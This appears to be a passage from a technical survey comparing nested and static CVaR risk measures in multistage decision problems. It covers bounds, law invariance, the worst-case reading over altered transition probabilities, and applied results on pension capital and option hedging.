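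The bound also becomes looser as the model becomes more detailed. On a uniform two-step tree with N branches per node, it can be up to N times static CVaR if 1/N is at most α and the second step requires the worst case. For example, with 40 branches per node, α = 5% and a cost of 1 in one of the 1,600 outcomes, static CVaR is 0.0125 and the bound is 0.5. Densing cites a theorem by Delbaen that, in continuous time, a time-consistent measure more conservative than CVaR is essentially the worst case. This fits the pattern on trees, where only the first step is guaranteed not to require the worst case, and that step becomes negligible as the steps shrink.

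### Beyond CVaR

Xin and Shapiro (2012), in *Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures*, study lower and upper bounds for the nested version of any coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the cost. They treat CVaR as a particular case, along with comonotonic measures, which add up exactly for costs that rise and fall together. Their bounds give a range for the nested value instead of only showing which measure is higher. Densing also credits them with a bound in terms of CVaR for a multiperiod measure different from nested CVaR.

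Ranges are especially useful in this wider class because exact comparisons are hard to compute. Iancu and colleagues prove that finding the tightest factor between two such measures is NP-hard even for a single step, so no algorithm can do it quickly in all cases unless P = NP. For CVaR, computing the factor by which nested can exceed static takes only a multiplication and a division. The factor by which static can exceed nested is harder to compute. On a tree with N branches per node, their algorithm takes time that grows like N to the power T².

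### Theorems and tendencies

The statement "nested CVaR is more conservative" can therefore be true or false depending on what it compares and for which costs.

| Statement about nested CVaR with the same α at every step | Status |
|---|---|
| It is at least the expected cost | Theorem |
| It is at least static CVaR at α, for every cost | False on a uniform tree with N branches per node if α is between 1/N and 1 |
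| It is at least static CVaR at α when the costs of the steps are independent | Theorem |
| It equals the highest possible cost when every branch leading there has probability α or more | Theorem |
| It is more than half of static CVaR at α, for non-negative costs | Theorem |
| It is at most static CVaR at αᵀ | Theorem |
| It is higher than static CVaR at α in models with many steps and a small α | Tendency |

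The guarantee in the first row cannot be strengthened to a static CVaR at any level below 1. On a uniform tree, a guarantee for static level α requires a second-step level of 1 − N(1 − α), which falls below any fixed number as N grows, unless α = 1. When costs can be positive or negative, the expectation is the only static CVaR that nested CVaR is guaranteed to equal or exceed on every tree.

The tendency in the last row arises partly because, for non-negative costs, nested CVaR can fall short of static CVaR by a factor of less than 2 but can exceed it by a factor of 1/αᵀ⁻¹, which grows with every step. Independent shocks and coarse scenario trees, both common in models, also push nested CVaR upward. These factors don't determine which value is larger in a particular model, especially one in which only some disasters come with early warning. In such a model, the only way to know whether nested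 CVaR is at least as large as static CVaR is to calculate both.

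## Why the nested value is not a statement about a tail of outcomes

A static CVaR of 60 at α = 5% means that the worst 5% of runs cost 60 on average, which anyone with enough records of past totals can check. In a two-step nested CVaR, each state that can follow the first step has a score equal to the average cost in the worst 5% of outcomes from that state. A nested value of 60 means that the worst 5% of those states have an average score of 60. Each further step adds another layer of scores.

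The runs that pass both selections make up a fixed 0.25% of all runs (0.05 × 0.05), but they are generally not the 0.25% with the highest costs. A run with a very high cost can drop out because its state looked harmless. It can also drop out because the second selection compares it only with other runs from the same state, and enough of those may cost even more.

### One loss, two ways to reach it

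Suppose that a run costs 1 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. There are two steps, and α = 0.1.

In one version, a single draw decides whether the loss occurs. The CVaR of that draw is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and nested CVaR is also 0.1 because nothing happens in the other step. In the other version, the loss occurs only if two successive draws are both bad, each with probability 10%. After a bad first draw, the loss makes up the entire worst tenth of possible outcomes, so that state has a risk value of 1. The state itself has a probability of 10%, so it makes up the entire worst tenth at the start, and nested CVaR is 1.

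The total cost has the same distribution in both versions, so static CVaR is 0.1 in both. The nested calculation also averages over 1% of runs in both. With two draws, these are exactly the runs that end in the loss. With one draw, the empty step provides no basis for ranking runs, so the tenth it keeps is no worse than the rest, and the average includes only a tenth of the runs with the loss.

For this loss, static CVaR at a level β of 1% or more is 0.01/β. It matches the nested value at β = 10% for the single draw and at β = 1% for the two draws. Other ways of splitting the same 1% give other levels:

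| Chance that the first draw goes wrong | Chance that the second then does | Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 | Matching static level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5 | 2% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2 | 5% |

So no conversion rate between nested and static levels exists, even for two steps and a single distribution of costs. One can calculate the matching level for a particular plan afterwards, but another plan may have a different one, and this can distort the ranking of plans. Compare a component that fails with probability 9% with a pair in which a backup takes over if the main component fails, and each of the two fails with probability 10%. A complete failure costs 1 either way. At α = 0.1 the single component has a nested CVaR of 0.9 and the pair has 1, so an agent that minimises nested CVaR chooses the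 single component, with nine times the chance of the same loss. Static CVaR is 0.9 for the single component and 0.1 for the pair. (This does not violate monotonicity, which applies only when one cost is at most the other in every run.)

A risk measure is law invariant if its value depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost. CVaR is law invariant, but nested CVaR is not, as Shapiro and Pichler (2016) point out in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*. According to *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018), nested measures keep generalised forms of the other standard axioms and lose only this one. Nested CVaR is therefore neither a static CVaR of the total cost nor a blend of static CVaRs at several levels, since both depend only on the distribution of the total cost.

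### Why no other coherent measure avoids this

Replacing CVaR with another coherent measure at each step doesn't help. Shapiro (2012) proves in *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* that, on finite scenario trees, the expectation and the maximum are the only law-invariant coherent risk measures whose composition can also be law invariant.

Kupper and Schachermayer prove a related theorem without assuming coherence. In their setting, costs are bounded and every date brings a new random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the earlier ones. A dynamic risk measure assigns a value at each date, is monotone and translation-invariant, and gives zero cost a value of zero. If it is also time consistent and relevant (any possible loss carries positive risk), and its value at the start is law invariant, then it must be the entropic measure from the earlier section on step length,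 for some value of its parameter γ. The possible values include the limiting cases γ = 0, which gives the expectation, and γ = ∞, which gives the worst case, as well as negative values, which describe a taste for risk. The measure is convex only if γ is at least 0, and coherent only if γ is 0 or ∞. The original proof relies on an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two periods are enough.

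To see why CVaR is excluded, let f(p) be the risk value of a cost of 1 that occurs with probability p. Take two independent events with probabilities p and q, where the second is resolved one step after the first.

- If the cost requires both events, the risk value after the first event is f(q). By positive homogeneity, the value at the start is f(p)·f(q). Law invariance requires it to equal f(pq).
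- If either event is enough, the risk value is 1 after the first event and f(q) without it. The value at the start is then f(p) + f(q) − f(p)·f(q). Law invariance requires it to equal f(p + q − pq).

These are the ordinary rules for the probability of "both" and of "either". The expectation satisfies them with f(p) = p, and the worst case with f(p) = 1 for every positive p. Apart from the worst case, the rule for "both" makes f a power of p, and the rule for "either" then allows only the first power, which is the expectation. For CVaR, f(p) = min(p/α, 1), which breaks both rules.

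Nested CVaR can be higher or lower than static CVaR, depending on how failures combine to cause a loss. If the loss occurs only when several independent failures all happen in turn, nested CVaR is at least as high as static CVaR, as in the example with two draws. If any one of the failures is enough to cause the whole loss, nested CVaR is at most as high, as in the previous section's fault example, where nested CVaR was 0.76 and static CVaR was 1. Compared with static CVaR, nesting therefore overstates the risk of a system with backups and understates the risk of one with many single points of failure.

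Kupper and Schachermayer relate the conflict to an older one in decision theory. Under the independence axiom of expected utility, the ranking of two gambles stays the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. They cite work by Machina and others showing that preferences that violate the axiom lead to inconsistency over time, at least without a suitable way of updating them. CVaR violates it in Gagne and Dayan's two-stage choice, where the gamble was riskier than playing safe on its own but less risky once each was mixed with a 90% chance of no cost.

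### Estimating the value and choosing α

Static CVaR at 5% can be estimated from 10,000 recorded total costs by averaging the 500 highest, but nested CVaR cannot be estimated this way. The one-draw and two-draw processes produce similar records of total cost, with a loss in about 1% of runs, so no calculation on those records can distinguish a nested value of 0.1 from a nested value of 1. Even if the loss probability is known to be exactly 1%, the bounds in the previous section show only that the two-step value lies between 0.05 and 1.

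Estimating the nested value therefore requires data on the intermediate states and on what follows each of them, whereas static CVaR needs only complete runs. The data requirement is manageable if the process has few states and returns to them often. Otherwise, a straightforward simulation has to branch at every step, and 1,000 draws per branch produce a billion outcomes after three steps.

The choice of intermediate states also affects nested CVaR. Suppose that a single draw decides the loss at the end of the run, and a monitor added halfway through flags 10% of runs, including all those that will end in the loss. If nobody can act on the flag, the loss in each run stays the same, yet nested CVaR rises from 0.1 to 1 because the process now has the two-draw form. Nested CVaR would still equal static CVaR if the monitor's signal were independent of the outcome, as Shapiro and Pichler note,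 or if it revealed the outcome completely. Partial information can raise nested CVaR or lower it. It lowers it in the fault example, where nested CVaR would be 1 if the first step gave no warning of the fault.

This can lead an agent to reject useful equipment. Suppose the operator can make a flagged run safe by accepting a certain loss of 0.3. An agent that minimises nested CVaR would accept this loss, because it gives an untreated flagged run a risk value of 1. At the start, the monitored process therefore has a nested CVaR of 0.3 and the unmonitored one 0.1, so the agent would refuse the monitor even if the monitor itself added no loss. An agent with a precommitted policy would have no reason to refuse, since it could plan to ignore the flag and keep its static CVaR at 0.1.

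Choosing α raises a similar problem. Suppose an operator would pay at most 0.5 to eliminate a 1% chance of losing 1. For static CVaR, this implies α = 2%. For nested CVaR, it implies α = 2% if a single draw decides the loss, but about 14% if the loss requires two successive draws with a 10% chance each, because (0.1/0.14)² is about 0.5. The operator's preferences about total outcomes are therefore not enough to determine α for nested CVaR.

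Iancu and colleagues list these difficulties among the drawbacks of composed measures. A risk manager has to specify a one-step measure for every future point, and even if the same one is used throughout, the combined measure has "no immediate relation" to it. They add that a static measure may be far easier to estimate from data or to infer from people's choices. They do not say how many managers feared overly conservative assessments, so those conversations are evidence that the worry exists, but not of how common it is.

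### A chain of certainty equivalents

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2011), in *On the economic interpretation of time consistent risk averse dynamic stochastic programming*, think practitioners avoid recursive objectives mainly because they lack an economic interpretation, and they offer one. They prove that the recursive value is the certainty equivalent of the final outcome under the agent's recursive preferences, which is the sure cost that the agent considers exactly as bad as the uncertain one. They also prove that this value is a chain of one-step certainty equivalents. At each step, the agent replaces the remaining risk with a sure amount, which becomes a possible outcome for the step before.

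Their example is an investor with two periods and two assets. One asset is riskless and has zero return, and the other doubles or halves in value with equal probability. The investor maximises half the expected final wealth plus half the average wealth in the worst 5% of outcomes. If the investor applies this criterion only at the start, the best plan is to put half the money in the risky asset and, after a rise, move everything into it. But after a rise the investor applies the criterion again and moves everything into the riskless asset. Per unit of starting wealth, the original plan has a value of 1.03 and the plan the investor actually carries out has a value of 0.94, while holding only the riskless asset has a value of 1. Under the recursive criterion, the investor holds the riskless asset throughout, and the value of 1 is an amount the investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio.

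Shapiro and Pichler similarly interpret the nested value as the total premium an agent pays when insuring one period at a time. In the two-draw example, cover for the second draw costs 1 after a bad first draw. Cover for the first draw must pay for that premium, so it also costs 1, and the agent pays 1 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1. Someone who really has to renew one-period cover at such prices would pay this amount. Two-period cover priced by static CVaR would cost 0.1 for the same protection.

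These interpretations restore part of what nesting loses, because they give the value a unit and a use, as the highest sure cost that the agent would accept to be rid of the risk. They also offer a way to choose α, by asking the agent about one-step gambles with sure amounts as outcomes, though its effect then compounds over the steps. But the proof by Rudloff and colleagues uses only monotonicity, translation invariance and a value of zero for zero cost. The expectation and the worst case also meet these conditions, so being a certainty equivalent does not establish how cautious a measure is or how often costs will exceed its value. Nor does it justify paying 1 to avoid the two draws. The agent is indifferent between paying and facing the draws because its criterion gives them the same value, which leaves open whether the criterion is sensible.

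### Information as part of the risk

One can also argue that the failure of law invariance is not a defect. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that law invariance is reasonable for a single step, because anything the distribution of a cost leaves out reflects only how the modeler wrote the cost down. Over several steps, the order in which people learn about a cost is a real feature of their situation. They propose a weaker requirement, adapted law invariance, under which the value may depend only on the distribution and the way information arrives. Nested CVaR meets this requirement. They also prove that any coherent, time-consistent and relevant measure that meets it and a continuity condition must apply a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs at each step. Nested CVaR is the simplest such measure apart from the expectation and the worst case.

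Some agents have good reason to care about how information arrives over time. An insurer that must hold capital against each year's valuation may have to raise money after bad news, even if the guarantee eventually costs nothing. A 10% chance of a severe interim valuation is a problem in itself for this insurer, and a measure based only on final totals would miss it. But if the insurer included the expense of raising money in its total costs, static CVaR would count that expense too.

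The defence supports some sensitivity to timing, but not necessarily the kind that nested CVaR has. A person who dislikes waiting would distinguish a draw resolved today from the same draw resolved next year. With the same α at every step, nested CVaR gives both the same value, and the value changes only when the draw is resolved in stages. That change doesn't depend on whether anyone can use the early information or suffers from receiving it. In the monitor example, the increase from 0.1 to 1 would be a legitimate preference only for an agent who considers a flag as bad as the loss itself, even though nine flags in ten lead to no loss.

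## Nested CVaR as a worst case over altered transition probabilities

The nested value can also be read as a guarantee against errors in the model. It is the highest expected total cost that could result if, at every step, the true probability of each transition were at most 1/α times the modelled one. This is because a one-step CVaR can weight an outcome by up to 1/α times its probability, a fact that earlier sections used without proof.

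### An adversary with a limit

Consider an adversary who tries to raise the expected cost of a single step by changing the probabilities of its outcomes. The adversary may multiply no probability by more than 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. If outcome x has the original probability p(x) and the new probability q(x), then

CVaR_α(X) = max over q of { sum of q(x)·x }, where 0 ≤ q(x) ≤ p(x)/α and the q(x) sum to 1

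This is the dual formula for CVaR. The machine from the first section costs 100 on 5% of days, 20 on 15% and nothing on the rest. At α = 0.1 the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 10, so it raises the chance of a cost of 100 from 5% to 50%. It assigns the other 50% to the cost of 20, leaving none for days without a cost. The expected cost is then 60, which is the CVaR.

The proof uses the minimisation formula from the first section. For any reserve z and any permitted q, the expected cost under q is at most z plus the expected excess over z under q. Since q is never more than p/α, that excess is at most E(max(X − z, 0))/α. The expected cost under q is therefore at most z + E(max(X − z, 0))/α for every z. The minimum of this bound over z is the CVaR, so no permitted q gives a higher expected cost than the CVaR. The adversary reaches the CVaR by raising the probabilities of outcomes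 to their limit of p/α, starting with the worst, until the probabilities add up to 1.

The set of permitted distributions is the risk envelope of CVaR. Every coherent risk measure has its own envelope and equals the worst-case expectation over it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains this for models with finitely many outcomes.

### A fresh limit at every step

Putting the dual formula into the recursion gives

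Vₜ(s) = c(s, π(s)) + max over q of { sum of q(s′)·Vₜ₊₁(s′) }, where q(s′) ≤ p(s′)/α

The adversary now chooses a distribution at every state and step, and a choice in one place doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere. Choosing the worst distribution separately at each state therefore also produces the worst combination overall, and the recursion collapses into a single statement about the total:

nested CVaR = the highest expected value of C₁ + … + C_T under any permitted transition probabilities

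A problem of this kind is a robust Markov decision process. The planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst member of the set. Here the set is rectangular, which means it contains every combination of the separate choices. Rectangularity lets dynamic programming solve the problem one step at a time.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that minimising nested CVaR and solving this robust problem lead to the same optimal actions. Part of the motivation was that a worst case over transition probabilities is easier to understand than the recursive definition of nested CVaR. Osogami also treats random costs, and sets separate limits on how much the adversary can change the cost and transition probabilities at each step. At α = 5%, the adversary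 can then make a bad cost and a bad transition in the same step up to 400 times as likely, compared with 20 times if a single CVaR covers both, as in the earlier recursion for independent costs.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) extend the equivalence to other coherent measures, continuous state spaces and infinite horizons with discounting. They describe the problem as a game in which the controller commits to a policy and nature responds with the most harmful distribution in each situation. They offer this as a "global interpretation" of an objective that is otherwise defined only step by step. For a fixed policy, the worst-case expectation is itself a coherent risk measure of the total cost. When the one-step measure is CVaR and the model satisfies certain monotonicity conditions, the same coherent measure applies to all policies,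 so minimising nested CVaR amounts to minimising a single, non-standard coherent measure of the total cost. That measure is still not law-invariant, because its envelope depends on how the outcomes unfold over time.

If the agent picks its actions at random and the CVaR at each step also covers that choice, the adversary can reweight the actions too, so the set of models in the equivalence depends on the policy. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, avoid this by applying the risk measure to each action separately and then averaging over the actions. Their version agrees with the usual one for deterministic policies.

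The entropic risk measure penalizes the adversary for departing from the model instead of setting a fixed limit. The adversary can choose any distribution over outcomes that are possible under the model, but the penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy between that distribution and the model's. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Between two distributions over whole runs, it equals the expected sum of the relative entropies at the separate steps. An adversary penalized once for the whole run therefore faces the same problem as one penalized at every step, so the static and nested values are equal. CVaR's limits at the separate steps do not combine into its limit on the whole run.

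### One budget or many

Static CVaR applies the dual formula to whole runs, so its adversary can multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) splits this multiplier into one factor for each step. The product of the factors along any path must be at most 1/α, so the steps share a single limit. The nested adversary can use a factor of 1/α at every step. At α = 0.05 over three steps, the probability of a path can grow at most 20-fold under static CVaR and up to 20³ = 8,000-fold under nested CVaR.

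In the two-step chain from the first section, A and B are equally likely at each step. At α = 0.5, the adversary can make A certain by doubling its probability. The nested adversary does this at both steps, while the static adversary can do it only once.

| Run | Cost | Probability in the model | Under the static adversary | Under the nested adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
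| A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, A | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The static adversary's limit applies to the whole run, which also explains why a precommitted policy changes α along the way. Chow and colleagues use a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler in which a transition with multiplier ξ changes the level for the rest of the run from α to αξ. In the chain, doubling the probability of the first A changes the level from 0.5 to 1, so the adversary can't alter the second step, which counts at its plain expectation. In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage choice, a multiplier of 10 also raises the level to 1. The decomposition holds for a fixed policy, but algorithms that use it to choose a policy can choose the wrong one.

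Chow and colleagues call the nested adversary very conservative and their own static adversary much less so, which is usually true. But the static adversary can save part of its budget for later and the nested one cannot, so static CVaR is higher in the earlier fault example, at α = 0.1. There, the static adversary cuts the chance of the branch without a fault from 0.95 to 0.5, a factor of about 0.53. It can then apply a factor of 19 at the second step, because the product of the two factors can be as large as 10. The nested adversary can apply a factor of at most 10 at that step, whatever happened before.

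The static adversary's choices may also need to depend on earlier transitions. Suppose that each A in the chain costs 2 when it occurs and that the process then continues from the same state after either transition. The totals are still 4, 2, 2 and 0. At α = 0.75, no run may have a probability above one third, so the adversary gives one third to each of the three costly runs, for an expected cost of 2.67. To do this, it makes the second A certain after a B but leaves its probability at one half after an A. An adversary that ignored the first transition would have to use the same probability in both cases and could reach only 2.33. Chow and colleagues write each multiplier as a function of the previous and current states, which is not enough here. Grand-Clément lets the altered probabilities depend on the whole history. The resulting set is not rectangular, since the limit on each run's probability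 links choices at different steps, and problems over such sets are generally hard to solve. The nested adversary needs to know only the current state and step.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

Under this interpretation, a nested CVaR of 60 at α = 5% means that the policy's long-run average cost is at most 60, provided the model understates no transition probability by more than a factor of 20. The guarantee is about the average over all runs, not over a tail, and it may not hold if the model is wrong in ways this assumption rules out.

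One assumption is that a transition's true probability is at most a fixed multiple of its modelled probability. A factor of 20 lets an event modelled at 50% become certain, but lets one modelled at one in a million rise only to one in 50,000. For a model fitted to raw frequencies, this limit is far too loose for common transitions and too strict for rare ones. After 1,000 observed transitions, a frequency of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the true probability cannot be 100%. An event with a true probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never having appeared, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero, which no multiple can raise.

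Osogami also finds this set inflexible because it has only one parameter. When α is small, the adversary gives the good outcomes zero probability, and when α is large, the set may be too small. Osogami's alternative corresponds to a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels, which can give great weight to bad outcomes while still giving the good ones some weight.

Choosing α by this ratio also gives levels very different from those normally used to measure tails. A modeller who thinks that no true probability is more than 1.1 times the model's should set α at 1/1.1, or about 91%. For the ten independent normal steps discussed earlier, this gives a nested margin of 1.8σ, compared with 20.6σ at α = 5%. A planner who applies the usual tail level of 5% at every step is preparing for a model whose probabilities could be too low by a factor of 20 everywhere. The large margin would be appropriate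 if the model were that poor.

Rectangularity adds the assumption that errors can recur at every step. This is an advantage of nesting when errors are systematic, because errors in successive probabilities multiply, so the compounding in nested CVaR is correct. Suppose that a disaster requires three failures in a row, each with a modelled probability of 1% and a true probability of 2%. The disaster is then eight times as likely as the model implies. Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 covers this error, but static CVaR covers it only at α = 1/8 or below, because its budget applies to the whole path. Small errors can also exhaust a static budget. If a model understates each transition probability on a path by 10%, it understates the path's probability by a factor of more than 20 after 32 steps.

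However, a rectangular set also contains combinations of errors that could not occur together. For example, a vehicle might pass one obstacle on its left and later another on its right, with a 5% probability in the model of drifting into each. A steady wind from one side might double the first probability and reduce the second to zero, or the reverse. Either way, the expected number of collisions stays at 0.1. The nested adversary at α = 0.5 can reverse the wind between the obstacles and so double both probabilities, which raises the expected number to 0.2. Rigter identifies this as a reason robust policies are often too conservative, since every transition can take its worst value at once.

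Some models between static and nested CVaR limit how often the adversary can act. Grand-Clément describes one, called "lightning does not strike twice", in which the adversary can change the transition probabilities at only a fixed number of steps. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, where a loss of 5 follows four successive branches that each have a probability of 10%, the highest expected loss at α = 0.1 is 0.005 with one change, 0.05 with two, 0.5 with three and 5 with four. The first value equals the static CVaR and the last equals the nested CVaR.

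The interpretation also assumes that the model's errors are unfavourable to the agent. That may be literally true against a human opponent who adapts to the agent's policy. Physical processes do not try to harm the agent, and if a plan was chosen without using the model, the errors could just as well help as harm. But an agent that optimises within a model tends to choose plans whose costs the model underestimates. If 100 plans all have a true expected cost of 100, and the model's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, the plan with the lowest estimate will have an estimated cost of about 75. Rigter describes a severe form of this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of data. A policy optimised in a model fitted to the data learns to exploit the model's inaccuracies in regions that the data do not cover.

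Some pessimism is therefore justified for an optimised plan, but the amount nested CVaR adds depends on how widely the modelled outcomes vary, not on how unreliable the model is. It adds a lot for a well-studied gamble and none for an action whose outcome the model wrongly treats as certain.

That last case shows the most serious gap in the guarantee, which is that the adversary cannot add a hazard that the model leaves out. Since q(s′) is at most p(s′)/α, a transition with a modelled probability of zero keeps a probability of zero at every α. Even in the limit as α approaches 0, the adversary can make a transition certain only if the model gives it a positive probability. One remedy is to give each conceivable hazard a small probability, but the result then depends on a guess with little evidence behind it. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise a guess of 0.1% to 2%, and a guess of 0.2% to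 4%.

A test by Chow and colleagues suggests that minimising static CVaR can help when hazards are missing from the model, although the guarantee does not explain this result. They planned routes for a simulated vehicle on a grid with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. To imitate errors in the map, they then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran the policies 400 times on the altered maps. The policy that minimised expected cost failed more than 120 times, while the policy that minimised static CVaR at α = 0.11 failed 5 times. The cost of successful runs was only about 4% higher under the static CVaR policy, at 18.9 instead of 18.1.

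If the planner's model treats a cell as empty, it gives a collision with an obstacle there zero probability, and no reweighting of the model can change that. The cautious policy probably succeeded because it kept its distance from the known obstacles to allow for random moves, and the displaced obstacles were close to their old positions. It would have had no such protection against an obstacle in the middle of an open area. The test did not include nested CVaR, so it does not show whether a separate limit at every step would have helped further.

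### Chance in the world and error in the model

Under the dual formula, an agent that knows the transition probabilities exactly and dislikes bad luck chooses the same plan as one that doesn't mind bad luck but distrusts the probabilities. The first agent is concerned with aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the model is known, and the second with epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the model itself. Rigter points out that the standard robust problem addresses only epistemic uncertainty, because it takes a plain expectation within each candidate model.

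The agents should respond differently to new data. As observations accumulate, the agent that distrusts the model has reason to raise α towards 1, because the model's possible error shrinks. The agent that dislikes bad luck has no such reason, because the next toss of a fair coin is just as uncertain however many tosses came before. A single α therefore cannot follow both rules, and the equivalence does not justify choosing α for one purpose and using it for the other.

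*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses a separate risk measure for each kind of uncertainty. Its motivating example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution exactly. Han and colleagues calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution, then average the results over the worst 50% of those distributions. They prefer this to merging both uncertainties into a single distribution and taking its worst 5%. The policymaker chooses the 5% based on whom they want to help and the 50% based on how cautious they want to be about the statistics.

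Their sequential version applies an inner risk measure to the randomness in states and costs, and an outer one to the agent's current beliefs about the transition probabilities. As data narrow those beliefs, the outer measure adds less and less, while the inner one keeps its full effect. Data should have this effect, but the compounding remains because the agent applies both measures at every step, so the adversary can pick a different plausible model each time. With the two levels from the income example, a path's probability could grow 40-fold per step and 64,000-fold over three steps.

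Rigter instead applies static CVaR in a model whose state includes the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. A single CVaR level then covers both bad luck and model error. This avoids imposing a new limit at every step, but the designer can no longer be cautious about one and neutral about the other.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also does not remove the conflict between law invariance and step-by-step planning. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the transition probabilities as random variables and determines which law-invariant risk measures over them are compatible with dynamic programming. Designers can use worst-case or best-case formulations, which dynamic programming can handle. Other measures will probably require more advanced methods, such as a larger state space or a return to nested risk measures.

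## Measured differences in capital, cost and behaviour

Nesting CVaR changes the risk value and may also change the decisions of an agent that minimises it. Applied studies measure both effects, which can differ greatly in size. For example, nesting can make the risk value several times as high but the results only slightly worse.

### Capital for a pension guarantee

A pension guarantee shows the effect on the value alone, because the insurer has no decisions to make. Devolder and Lebègue (2016), in *Compositions of Conditional Risk Measures and Solvency Capital*, consider an insurer that receives a single €1,000 contribution and promises to repay it at maturity with 1.5% annual interest. The insurer keeps 40% of its portfolio in shares and the rest in risk-free assets, which also earn 1.5%. The insurer therefore falls short only if the portfolio earns less than the risk-free rate. The shares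 follow a standard random-walk model fitted to the Belgian BEL 20 index from 1991 to 2013. The required capital is the extra sum the insurer must hold in risk-free bonds from the start.

The table gives this capital as a share of the contribution, calculated from the paper's formulas with yearly steps. The starting point is α = 1%, the level in the Swiss Solvency Test, which sets insurers' capital from a one-year CVaR.

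| Years to maturity | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Nested CVaR with rising α | CVaR in the last year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 38% | 84% | 34% | 4% |
| 20 | 45% | 97% | 23% | 0% |
| 45 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns mix CVaR with the expectation. With rising α, the level is 1% in the final year and increases evenly with time to maturity, reaching 100%, the plain expectation, at eight years or more. The last column uses CVaR at 1% in the final year and the expectation in every earlier year.

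Capital of 100% equals the present value of the whole promise, so the insurer could pay in full even if its portfolio became worthless. Yet in this model, the chance of any shortfall falls from 43% for a one-year contract to 11% for a 45-year one, because shares have more time to outperform the risk-free rate. For the ten-year contract, the static capital would be too small in about one case in 250, and the nested capital in about one case in 50 million billion.

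Shorter steps raise the capital requirement further. For a one-year contract, the same formula gives 75% with weekly steps and 17% with a single yearly step. Devolder and Lebègue choose yearly steps to match the accounts, and note that weekly steps would mean about 2,340 iterations over 45 years. In a related paper, *Iterated VaR or CTE measures* (2017), they warn that iterated measures can make capital expensive and that the safety level should be chosen carefully.

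Using CVaR only in the last year can require too little capital. It requires none for the 20-year contract, even though that contract has about a one-in-five chance of a shortfall. Devolder and Lebègue suggest treating this measure as a lower bound.

### Hedging an option

Zhang and Godin test behaviour more directly, because they trained static and nested agents on the same task. Each agent sells a one-year call option, worth about 12, on a basket of four American bank stocks. The option lets its buyer purchase the basket for 100, the basket's starting price. The agent then trades the stocks on each of 252 days to offset its risk, paying a 0.1% fee on every trade.

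Zhang and Godin trained one static agent and six nested agents at each of four levels of α, then tested them on 10,000 simulated price paths. The nested agents differed in the function used to estimate CVaR during training. The table gives the static CVaR at 5% of each agent's final loss, whatever α the agent was trained with, so that all the results are on the same scale.

| α in training | Average profit, static | Average profit, nested | Worst 5% of losses, static | Worst 5% of losses, nested |
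|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.3 | −1.2 to −1.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 to 5.0 |
| 5% | 0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 to 5.4 |
| 2.5% | 0.1 | −1.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 to 6.2 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −2.4 to −1.4 | 7.6 | 7.0 to 9.0 |

At α = 5%, the nested agents earn on average about 1.3 less than the static agent, which is roughly a tenth of the option's price. Their extra caution does not reduce the worst losses, but it makes their results less variable, with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 1.9 compared with 2.6 for the static agent.

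The difference comes largely from how many shares the agents hold. According to Zhang and Godin, the static agent holds more because expected gains on shares can offset hedging losses by the end of the year. The nested agents hold fewer because larger positions add risk along the way. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) theoretically compares static and nested versions of a mean-variance objective. The static version accounts for how results at different steps vary together, while the nested version counts each step's variance separately. The paper argues that this can make nested objectives too aggressive in some cases and too conservative in others.

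The results at α = 1% are of little use for comparing the two objectives, because training went badly. The static agent trained at 1% lost an average of 9.4 in its worst 1% of runs. The static agent trained at 5% lost an average of only 5.3 in its worst 1%, although it was not trained for that tail. Zhang and Godin suggest that the training data contained too few extreme losses.

The gap in risk values is much wider. At α = 5%, the nested agents' estimated values range from 108 to 138, while the static agent's is about 16. The nested values are 6.6 to 8.4 times the static value at this level, and 4.8 to 18.6 times across all four levels. Zhang and Godin applied a slower estimation method to two of the nested agents and got values of 150 and 154, about nine times the static value.

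These risk values exclude the payment the agent receives for the option. On the same basis, the nested agents' static CVaR is only 4% to 7% higher than the static agent's. In this case, the nested value is seven to nine times the static one, but the nested agents' tail of total losses is only slightly worse.

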